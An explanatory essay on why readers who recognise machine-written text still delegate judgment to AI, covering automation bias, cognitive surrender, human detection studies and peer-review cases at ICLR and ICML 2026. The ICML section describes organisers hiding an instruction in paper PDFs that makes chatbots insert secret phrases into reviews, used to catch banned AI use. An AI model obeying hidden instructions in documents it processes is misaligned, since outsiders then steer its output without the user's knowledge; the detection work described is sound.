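# Why people who can detect machine-written text still hand the next judgment to AI

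## Detecting machine-written text and judging it are different tasks

Generative AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, code or images in response to a written request. Many people now use them at work, so some of the reports, job applications, essays, journal submissions and software that people have to judge are machine-written, meaning that a generative AI model produced all or most of the text or code. Some readers notice this, and some of those readers then give the decision to an AI tool as well, although they know the subject and could decide for themselves. Researchers explain this behaviour in several ways and disagree about whether it is a failing.

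### One report and three questions

In an invented but ordinary case, a manager at a wholesale company receives a nine-page report from a colleague, who proposes moving the firm's deliveries to a new haulage contractor and puts the saving at 14 per cent. She has to decide whether to approve the move. Half a page in, she recognises the prose, because her own chatbot produces pages like this every day. The report has paragraphs all of one length, a heading every few lines, and a summary at the end that repeats the one at the beginning. She is right that a chatbot wrote it. The colleague typed in a few notes and sent on the result.

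She pastes the nine pages into her own chatbot and asks whether to approve the proposal. A few seconds later she has a summary, a list of strengths, two minor concerns and a recommendation to go ahead. She approves the proposal without ringing him to ask about it or opening the invoices, then opens the next message.

When the report arrived, she could have asked who wrote it, whether it was right, and what she should do about it. Detection, a person's correct recognition that a text is machine-written, answers only the first question. It doesn't establish whether the report is right, because both chatbots and colleagues can write accurate or inaccurate reports. Even an accurate report doesn't settle what to do. The saving may be real and the manager may still have good reason to refuse. For instance, the present contractor may be the only one that delivers on Saturdays, which everyone in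 the office knows but the report doesn't mention.

In her case, the judgment that follows reading is an approval. A teacher gives a grade, an editor decides whether to publish, and a programmer accepts or rejects a change to the code. In each of these jobs, a person can be quite sure whether a machine wrote a text and still have no idea what to decide.

### Why authorship shows sooner than error

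The evidence about authorship is in the style, so the manager can recognize it without knowing anything about haulage, as long as she has seen a lot of chatbot prose. She may be mistaken, since people differ in how well they detect machine-written text, but she forms the impression during reading she would do anyway.

She cannot tell from the report alone whether the 14 per cent is right. She would need last year's invoices, the new contractor's price list and fuel surcharge terms, and enough experience to see which cost the report leaves out. Checking could take an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of checking is harder with generative AI than with earlier systems. An older system typically gave a single output, such as a risk score, which the person in charge had to check. A long text or a program often has no single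 correct answer to compare it with, and it may also contain hallucinations, which are inaccurate or invented statements presented as fact.

The difficulty varies with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines verifiability as how hard and costly it is to validate an outcome. A mathematical proof ranks high because a program can check it. Open-ended research ranks low, so anyone who delegates it needs either a very trustworthy recipient or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. The haulage proposal is closer to research than to a proof. Two other properties in the framework make it harder still: the decision needs a lot of context, such as the Saturday deliveries, and the manager cannot easily undo a signed contract.

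Style can also mislead a reader about accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent prose or citations as signs that a chatbot's answer was accurate, and another in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). The polish by which the manager recognises a chatbot's work may therefore also make the work look sound to her, though neither impression is based on the invoices.

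Detecting machine-written text can help a reader decide what to check first. If she knows that chatbots sometimes invent references, she can start with those, but she still has to look them up to find out whether they exist.

### Delegation, abdication and oversight

Delegation means giving the next step to an AI tool, whether or not anyone checks the result. The manager delegates when she asks her chatbot whether to approve the report, even if she then checks its answer line by line.

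Others define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, uses the word to mean transferring authority to carry out a task, so that a system can act on the user's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues require much more, including an assignment of responsibility, accountability for the outcome and continuous monitoring of performance. By their standard, the manager's delegation is badly incomplete. The chatbot in effect made the decision, but she remained accountable because the approval carries her name, and nobody monitored its performance.

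Abdication means delegating a judgment that one is able to make and responsible for, without checking the result. A lecturer who knows the field and has the duty to mark an essay abdicates by entering a chatbot's mark without reading the essay. The term applies only when all of these conditions are met. A temporary assistant who is unable to mark the essay has not abdicated, and the fault lies with whoever gave him the job. A lecturer who reads the essay afterwards and corrects the mark has not abdicated either, because she has checked the result.

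The complaint is older than chatbots. In *High output management*, the Intel executive Andrew Grove told managers that delegation without follow-through is abdication. But "abdication" is a critical term, and people who think delegating to AI is a reasonable use of time do not accept that it describes what they do.

Oversight means examining an AI system's work closely enough to find and correct its errors. For example, an editor oversees a machine-written article when she opens every reference and removes the ones that do not exist. Mitchell and colleagues define oversight more broadly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and they point out that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. This distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk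 systems. As they summarise it, this includes being able to interpret a system's output, disregard it, and stay alert to one's own tendency to rely on it too much. The manager's company could truthfully state that a person approved the haulage proposal, but the approval alone would not show that anyone oversaw it.

### Two kinds of error with an automated aid

Psychologists studied reliance on machines long before chatbots, mostly in aviation and other work where operators watch instruments. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver might follow his navigation system onto a closed road despite a closure sign in front of him.

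*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, describes two kinds of error that the bias leads to. A person commits an error of commission by following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A person commits an error of omission by missing a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it.

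In one of Skitka's experimental tasks, students watched gauges on a simulated flight display and had to press a button when a gauge moved into the red zone. An automated aid prompted them to respond, but Skitka told them that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. Following a prompt that the gauges contradicted was an error of commission, and failing to respond to a gauge in the red when the aid gave no prompt was an error of omission.

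The manager could make either kind of error. Suppose her chatbot describes the 14 per cent saving as well supported, but an invoice attached to the same message shows a much smaller one. If she approves anyway, she makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that the new contract carries a heavy penalty for early termination, which is missing from the chatbot's list of two minor concerns. If she overlooks the penalty because the list looked complete, she makes an error of omission. The error of omission is probably harder to notice afterwards, because there is no wrong statement for someone to find and dispute.

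Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right. A lawyer has become complacent if she compared a tool's summaries with the original contracts for a year, found them accurate, and stopped opening the contracts. Complacency concerns how closely a person watches a system, while automation bias concerns which evidence the person acts on. The two are hard to separate in practice, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both. It links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a manager with forty unread messages.

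### Offloading a task and surrendering a judgment

Cognitive offloading is deliberately giving a mental task to an external tool, as when the manager has a spreadsheet add up the delivery costs and then considers the total. Using a tool this way is not necessarily neglectful. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review that much of the later work cites, defines the term more broadly as any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, including setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

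In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined a newer term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The manager surrenders in this sense if she reads the recommendation to approve and then believes the proposal is good without having weighed it.

Their account adds a third system to psychology's familiar division between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 3 is artificial reasoning that a person can call on from outside. In offloading, the person thinks before and after using the tool, and takes what it supplied into account when deliberating. In surrender, the person has at most a brief intuition before seeing the AI's answer, then repeats that answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on generative AI and mathematics learning, makes the same distinction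 based on who keeps control of the problem's structure. A student who gives the arithmetic to a calculator still has to work out which sum to do. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes output that supports the user's judgment from output that replaces it.

Shaw and Nave also separate surrender from automation bias, which they treat as a matter of specific errors. Surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the system, and it can be present even when the answer is correct. If the haulage proposal is a good one, the manager has made no error of either kind, but she may still have surrendered. The concept is useful because it covers such cases, but it is hard to apply because a colleague watching her would see the same paste, answer and approval whether or not she thought about the recommendation. Shaw and Nave have to infer surrender indirectly,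 chiefly from whether people's accuracy rises and falls with the accuracy of the AI they consult.

The term "surrender" also leaves open whether people know they are deferring and whether they are wrong to do so. Shaw and Nave call surrender an "uncritical abdication of reasoning itself", which sounds like a criticism, but they also write that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best available choice. They think users may not know when they have deferred. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which applies the idea to software teams, says that surrender can be intentional and describes offloading as a rational choice about productivity.

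### Why the behaviour is puzzling

Detecting machine-written text seems like a reason to take more care. A colleague who writes nine pages himself has at least had to put the argument together. If he sent on a chatbot's output, nobody may have considered the 14 per cent yet, and the manager may be the first person able to do so. The same doubts apply to her own chatbot. Chatbot companies tell users that the systems make mistakes and that they should check the answers, so she almost certainly knows this.

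Knowing that an aid is fallible may prevent fewer errors than one would expect. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid was fallible, and on average they thought it less reliable than it was, yet they made both kinds of error. But they were watching gauges and did not have to identify who had written anything. Shaw and Nave's participants were solving reasoning problems with a chatbot supplied by the researchers. Both sets of experiments concern reliance on an aid, which is close to delegation, and neither measures detection. Few studies have measured detection and delegation in the same people, so the link between them in the manager's case is mostly inferred.

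There are four main explanations for what she did, and more than one could apply to the same person at once.

- She stopped judging without noticing, because a fluent and finished answer was in front of her before she had begun to form her own.
- She made a sensible choice about effort, given how many documents she has to deal with, how often the tool is right, and how little care the sender seems to have spent on this one.
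- Her workplace rewards quick approvals, and if the contract goes badly she can share the blame with the chatbot.
- The design of the tools and her long use of them have weakened her ability to judge such a report, so that doing it herself is now harder than it used to be.

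## Who can detect machine-written text, and whether detection changes how they judge it

For years, most experiments suggested that people were little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. More recent work has found some people who are very good at it. Nearly all of this research measures detection alone, and only a few studies also examine what people do once they know, or believe, that a machine wrote something.

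### Five readers and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and explain why. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, wrote the other half from the same headlines. In one of the five batches, the researchers disguised the machine-written articles by paraphrasing them sentence by sentence, and in another by telling the model which habits to avoid.

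Five freelancers with varied backgrounds read the first batch of 60 articles. Four of them either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. These four flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written articles, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their confidence still averaged 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The fifth freelancer, who edited machine-written text every day, judged nearly every article correctly.

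To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who worked in editing or writing and often used language models, and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Five passed. Four of those scored at least 90 per cent on the full batch and joined the original top performer on a panel of five. None received any training or feedback. On the first batch, the panel's members caught 93 per cent of the machine-written articles on average and wrongly flagged between 3 and 4 per cent of the human ones.

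In Russell and colleagues' study, the panel's majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles. Individual results were more uneven. One member took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and missed all 30 disguised o1-pro articles. Another wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude batch. Someone reading a report alone has no majority vote to correct her, so the individual results are a better guide to how well she could detect machine-written text.

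The panel cited vocabulary, such as the words "testament" and "crucial", in just over half of their explanations, and sentence structure, including the habit of listing things in threes, in about a third. Some explanations pointed to quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One member had learned to look at names, since 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. The unsuccessful readers looked at vocabulary too, but treated any unusual word as suspicious. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

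The annotators rarely mentioned factual accuracy in these explanations. The researchers did not investigate it because it did not seem to be an important cue for the annotators. The annotators could therefore tell whether a human or a machine wrote nearly every article without determining whether any of the articles were accurate.

### The same test in nine languages

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 19 annotators, who all had training in language technology and read texts in their native language. They averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy over 8,778 examples in nine languages. They noticed that human authors gave more concrete details, such as exact dates and the names of institutions, and that machine-written texts missed regional and religious nuances.

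However, the annotators usually had an easier task than the manager. In most tests they saw two texts, knew that a person had written one of them, and had to say which. The manager had one report and nothing to compare it with. Only two datasets used single texts with a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy on these was 80 per cent for Russian academic summaries and 50 per cent, or chance level, for short Arabic tweets in dialect. Even with pairs, the annotator who read Vietnamese Wikipedia articles was right only 51 per cent of the time.

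Wang and colleagues chose experts to find the upper limit of human detection, and Russell and colleagues had the same aim. An employer can't use either study to estimate what share of its staff would recognise a chatbot's report.

### Ordinary readers

Earlier research on ordinary readers produced much lower figures. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarises some of them. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged the origin of personal profiles with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. Training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55 per cent. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6 per cent, and preferred the rhythm of the machine-written poems. These results are mostly out of date, because the models are obsolete and many more people have now read a great deal of chatbot prose.

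Whether ordinary readers have improved is less clear. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy still clustered around chance. Only two of 24 estimates for text were statistically above 50 per cent. Members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly identified the authorship of personal statements 56 per cent of the time, and experienced surgeons did so 54 per cent of the time for full-length manuscripts in their own field.

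The count of two in 24 somewhat understates how well readers can detect machine-written text. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, so a study with very few readers could not pass the test however well they did. In one of the reviewed studies, two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme spotted machine-written statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, yet this did not count as above chance. Recent studies may also use older models. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reported that 1,054 participants could not distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, but they used nothing newer than GPT-4o, and about 98 per cent of their items were machine-written, which left few human texts for comparison.

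Some readers also seem to confuse who wrote a text with whether it is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants recognised 58.6 per cent of the false machine-written items as machine-written, but only 44.6 per cent of the true ones. One plausible reason is that they took doubtful claims as a sign of machine writing. A reader who does this will tend to miss accurate machine-written reports and may wrongly suspect that a machine wrote an inaccurate human one.

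*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that participants who were told after each text whether they had been right became better at detecting machine-written text and at knowing when they couldn't tell. Frequent users may acquire the skill this way too. Someone who asks a chatbot for text every day knows where that text came from, so she sees many correctly labelled examples without trying.

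### Newer models, and detection by AI

Nobody appears to have published a test of human readers on text from the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether Russell and colleagues' panel would still do as well. There is much better evidence on AI models as detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single document and a plain question about its origin. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Accuracy this high is recent. When Russell and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it caught 78 per cent and wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the human articles, even with a guidebook based on their panel's own clues.

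The price has fallen too. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking a thousand documents with one of OpenAI's models at $27, or under three cents each, while the freelancers on the human panel each earned $2 per article. Readers can therefore ask AI whether a text is machine-written, as well as leave the next judgment to it. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story in a prize competition. But these results are about models, and don't show that the people who consult them have become any better at noticing machine-written text.

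### The overlap between detecting and using

The people who were best at detecting machine-written text used language models constantly for writing. They are also likely to have a chatbot open when a machine-written report arrives, as the manager did, but this doesn't establish that the best detectors delegate the most.

Russell and colleagues did not test whether people who can detect machine-written text delegate judgment to AI, since they never asked anyone to approve, grade or answer an article. Most of the panel worked as editors, writers or proofreaders, and people who correct text for a living may be more inclined than most to check it rather than delegate. The study also had nine annotators in all, and the researchers chose the panel for its skill at detection. Frequent chatbot use was not enough on its own to make someone a good detector, since half of the ten recruits failed the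 first test, and one of the four poor detectors used chatbots daily, though not for writing.

### Readers who do not think to ask

Everyone in these tests knew they were being asked who wrote the text. Outside an experiment, people have to think of the question themselves. In one small study in Ramos's review, participants who were warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who weren't warned.

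In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied what people assume about a message when nobody mentions that AI might have written it. They asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application from a nanny. They told one group that the sender had written it unaided, a second that a chatbot had written it, and a third only that either was possible. They told the fourth group nothing about who wrote it, as happens with most email. Everyone then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness.

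Readers who knew that a chatbot had written the email judged the sender much more harshly than readers who believed that the sender had written it. Readers with no information were just as favourable as those who believed a person had written it. This is informative because of what a suspicious reader ought to do. Zhu and Molnar describe the impression formed under uncertainty as a weighted average:

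I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_H is the reader's impression of a sender who certainly wrote the message, I_AI is the impression of one who certainly used AI, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader gives to each case, which add up to 1. Suppose a sender scores 6 in the first case and 4 in the second. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should give a 5. The readers with no information in effect gave a 6, so they either thought AI use very unlikely or did not consider it. Even readers who had just learned that AI use was possible gave ratings closer to those for a human author. Yet 46 per cent of participants had themselves used generative AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

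Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants and different messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile, and got the same results (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

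That last result limits what we can infer from the expert panel. Frequent users may recognise machine-written text when asked to look for it, but not look for it in their own inbox. The experiments also have limits, because the situations were hypothetical and Zhu and Molnar measured impressions of the sender without testing whether readers could identify the author. A nine-page report also offers far more clues than a short email. Even so, the manager, who noticed without prompting, may be less typical than she seems.

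### Whether knowing the origin changes the checking

A reader can think badly of a sender without examining the message more closely. The manager might decide that her colleague is lazy and still not open the invoices. Much of the research on disclosure measures only opinions of this kind. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 people, but they measured how people perceived a piece of communication. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is a little more relevant, because it found that a label makes people believe content less. But believing a message less is different from checking it, and a reader may discount true statements along with false ones.

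Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, took more direct measurements by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short files of code. Some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. People had written all of the code, so any difference in how reviewers read it came from the label. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 per cent longer where the code was complex, but the jumps their eyes made between resting points stayed about the same length. Shorter jumps usually indicate more detailed reading, so the researchers concluded that reviewers had spent more time without becoming more thorough.

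The extra time may have been useful, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Their own study can't show whether it was, because they planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, and told participants they wouldn't. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with it.

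In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the errors that people fixed and recorded their use of an AI tool. They gave 28 programmers, mostly students, three projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, which writes code inside the programmer's editor. The researchers chose prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers in a program for managing a zoo. They told a random half of the programmers beforehand that Copilot had written the code. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the bugs, and could use Copilot to help.

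The programmers who knew the code's origin fixed 58 per cent of the bugs on average, compared with 45 per cent for the others. They also searched more, reported a heavier mental workload and used Copilot more often. Knowing the origin thus went with both better checking and more use of an AI tool, which can itself help a person check. Some participants, for example, had Copilot write comments explaining lines of code they suspected.

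Of these studies, this one comes closest to the manager's situation, but its groups had only 14 people each, and the difference in bugs fixed was only just statistically significant. The programmers also had to look for errors, whereas the manager only had to say yes or no. Even those who knew the code was machine-written left more than four bugs in ten unfixed. The most important difference is that Tang and colleagues told one group where the code came from instead of letting people detect it. When they asked the other 14 programmers afterwards, 11 said they hadn't realised an AI had written the code. The other three may have detected it, but they are too few to show whether detection has the same effect as being told.

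Both experiments also gave people time to do the job properly, which many workplaces don't. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses what software practitioners write about their work. Practitioners say that scepticism towards AI code makes them review it in more depth, but that a growing volume of code to review wears down their motivation. These are opinions and not measurements, but if they are right, a person who reviews four files carefully in a laboratory might be less careful with the fortieth file of a working week.

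### An experiment that would measure both

No published experiment appears to have measured detection and later delegation in the same people, though one would not be especially difficult to run. The participants would have to be able to make the judgment themselves, so researchers might recruit purchasing managers and first ask them to assess a few short proposals without an AI tool, to measure how many errors each person can find.

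Each participant would then get a random mix of human-written and machine-written proposals, similar in length and subject. The researchers would plant the same errors in both kinds, such as a total that doesn't match its figures or a missing cost. The participant would approve or reject each proposal, and could use a chatbot. Software would record whether she let the chatbot decide and whether she opened the figures afterwards.

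The researchers would have to ask participants who wrote each proposal. Asking before the decision would make participants think of AI, and the warned participants in Ramos's review show how large that effect can be. If the researchers ask afterwards, participants' decisions may influence their answers. They could ask half of the participants before and half after, and see whether the results differ.

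Researchers can't randomly assign who detects machine-written proposals, and people who detect them well may also be heavy users who send everything to a chatbot, whoever wrote it. Comparing each participant's behaviour across proposals would partly solve this, since someone who delegates every decision would treat all the proposals the same way. Researchers could also show a separate group randomly assigned labels, as in the eye-tracking study, to isolate the effect of believing that a machine wrote the text.

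If participants delegated more often after detecting a machine-written proposal but found just as many of the planted errors, the chatbot would probably be helping them to check. If they delegated more often, opened the figures less and missed more errors, that would be direct evidence of the manager's behaviour. If they delegated human-written and machine-written proposals equally often, recognising the prose would not have affected what the manager did next, and she would have pasted in the report even if her colleague had written it himself.

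## Documented cases in peer review, journalism, hiring and grading

The haulage manager is invented, but real people have done parts of what she did. The best records come from peer review, because two large machine-learning conferences looked for AI use in tens of thousands of reviews. Most of this evidence shows that reviewers gave work to a chatbot, but not whether they had first recognised the paper as machine-written.

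### ICLR 2026

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a conference or journal publishes them. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue for AI research, several reviewers each write a report on a paper and score it. An area chair responsible for a batch of papers then weighs the reports. For the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

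ICLR's rules let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they posted. In November 2025, many authors complained that their reviews looked machine-written. One said a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse the submissions, and Pangram, which sells software that detects machine-written text, accepted. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could run its detector on all of them.

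Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The submitted papers contained less machine-written text. About 61 per cent were mostly human-written, 9 per cent were more than half AI text, and several hundred were fully AI-generated. ICLR had rejected and removed some of the fully AI-generated papers before Pangram could count them.

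Pangram has a commercial interest in these results, so its error rates matter. It ran the same detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed, and the detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated. It therefore seems unlikely that many of the 15,899 were purely human work. But the detector might class a review as fully AI-generated if the reviewer read the paper, reached her own judgment and had a chatbot turn her notes into a report. The 2022 reviews included no such cases, so that test doesn't cover this kind of mistake.

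Emi reports that reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores. He argues that if reviewers had only used AI to phrase their own opinions, the average score should have been the same, so some of them must have left the judgment to AI too. The argument isn't conclusive, because reviewers who use a chatbot may be more lenient to begin with, or have less time to find faults.

*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Verma and his colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. A reviewer who copied a chatbot's verdict would therefore tend to give a high score. Together with the previous finding, this makes it likely that some ICLR reviewers delegated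 the judgment itself to AI, but it doesn't show how many.

The ICLR figures are evidence only that reviewers delegated their reviews to AI. To match the manager's behaviour, a reviewer would also have to notice that the paper was machine-written. ICLR received nearly four reviews per paper, so if the AI-generated reviews were spread evenly, hundreds of them would have concerned the fully AI-generated papers. Emi doesn't report the actual overlap, and no detector can establish what a reviewer noticed before opening a chatbot.

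At ICLR, authors detected machine-written text in reviews that other people had delegated to AI. Emi lists clues such as bold headings of two or three words followed by a colon, and requests for experiments very like those already in the paper. ICLR (2025) told authors who received reviews with false claims or invented references to send the area chairs a confidential message with the evidence.

In its response, ICLR used software to identify machine-written reviews and left the decisions about them to people, whereas the manager had recognised the prose herself and let software decide. According to ICLR, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated the flag as one possible sign of low quality, because the organisers didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound and who had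 only had help with the wording.

They took more care over papers that cited publications that didn't exist. An automated tool compared references with bibliographic databases, but it wrongly flagged many of them, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then programme chairs checked the flagged references by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. This was oversight in the strict sense, and it took a lot of work.

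### ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) obtained firmer evidence about individual reviewers by setting a trap. Its organisers had found the research community divided over AI in reviewing, so they offered two policies. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish a review. Even Policy B did not let reviewers delegate the judgment. The version the organisers had included in a survey of reviewers required them to do the assessment and the writing themselves.

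Reviewers said which policy they wanted when they enrolled. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers assigned Policy A, which banned LLM use, only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

To set the trap, the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both in the review. A person reading the PDF wouldn't see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file would normally process it with the rest of the text. If both phrases appeared in the review, the reviewer had almost certainly uploaded the paper and used the chatbot's output, since the odds of picking any particular pair were below one in ten billion. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction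 more than 80 per cent of the time. A person checked every match in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was reporting it. The organisers put the probability of even one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

They caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

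Many of the reviewers also lost papers of their own. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that ICML requires each submission to have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. When a reciprocal reviewer broke the ban, the organisers rejected the submission that person was nominated for. They rejected 497 papers this way, belonging to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Some accounts wrongly attribute the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, as ICML's first announcement did until the organisers corrected it a week later.

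The 1 per cent is a minimum, because the method catches only people who upload the file and copy the output with little change, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The figure also can't be compared with Pangram's 21 per cent to judge how honest the two conferences are. Pangram checked every ICLR review for machine-written prose, under rules that allowed some AI use. ICML acted only on people who had accepted a total ban, but divided the number it caught by all reviews, including those under Policy B.

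Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Flagged reviewers may have read the paper closely and used a chatbot only to write up their assessment. Each of them left in two phrases that a chatbot had been told to insert, which is a small hint to the contrary. But the organisers meant the phrases to be inconspicuous, so even a careful reader could have missed them.

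About nine in ten of the flagged reviewers had no more than half of their reviews flagged. The trap may have missed AI use in some of their other reviews, but many people seem to have delegated some papers and reviewed the rest themselves. ICML has both the reviews and the papers, so it could test whether a given reviewer was more likely to delegate machine-written papers than human-written ones. A positive result would come closer to the manager's case than any figure published so far, although it wouldn't prove that the reviewer had recognised the prose. The published counts cover only AI use in the reviews, so this case too is evidence only of delegation.

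### What reviewers report about themselves

Surveys can cover uses of AI that leave no trace in the text. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53 per cent of reviewers used AI tools. Frontiers argues for more use of AI in reviewing, and it describes the figure inconsistently. Its guide for early-career researchers, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the same 53 per cent as people who "have tried" AI while reviewing, which could mean once.

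Reviewers most often used AI to write reports (59 per cent), summarise a paper's findings (29 per cent) and flag misconduct (28 per cent), according to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by NISO, an American standards body for publishing. Use ranged from 31 per cent in North America to 77 per cent in China. In Frontiers' guide, the share who use AI to examine a paper's methods, statistics or logic is only about 19 per cent. Those tasks are the core of the judgment, so the 53 per cent figure for AI use greatly overstates how many reviewers say they delegate that judgment.

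A smaller survey separates the uses more clearly. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 113 of 348 physical scientists said that they had used AI to help with reviewing. Of these, 73 had put a finished review into a tool to improve the language, and 46 had used one to digest or summarise the paper. Only six had uploaded a full paper and asked for a review of it, and another six had done so with part of a paper. (People could give more than one answer.)

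That is far below what one would expect from Pangram's 21 per cent. Physicists may behave differently from AI researchers, and people are probably reluctant to admit to a practice that many publishers forbid. But 30 of IOP Publishing's respondents had used AI to translate a review into English, and 15 had used it to expand a simple review or a list of points into a longer review. Either practice could produce text that a detector classes as AI-generated, even when the judgment was the reviewer's own. The rate of delegated judgment at ICLR may therefore be well below 21 per cent, though the higher scores make it unlikely to be close to zero.

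In IOP Publishing's survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought they could accurately identify an AI-written review of a paper they had co-authored. This measures confidence rather than skill, and it concerns the reviews people receive. In the comments, one respondent mentioned using AI to detect AI use in a manuscript. A reviewer who does that presumably has some suspicion already, but still has to judge the paper.

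### Recht's objection

Machine-learning researcher Ben Recht thinks the ICML affair reveals more about the conference than about the reviewers. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, on the blog argmin, he mocks the survey behind the two policies, which went to 500 reviewers and got 74 answers, and calls the enforcement a sting operation. ICML's organisers had warned that a review system that failed to adapt would become meaningless. Recht replies that "it's already meaningless" because the conference received more than 33,000 submissions and will accept what he calls a random 20 to 25 per cent of them.

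He argues that reviewing at this scale can only work through rules and forms, and that each attempt to repair it adds more of them. The added rules and forms make the work more burdensome for people, so they hand it to language models, and more mechanical, so the models are better suited to it. He expects next year's reviewers to simply check for hidden text before they upload a paper.

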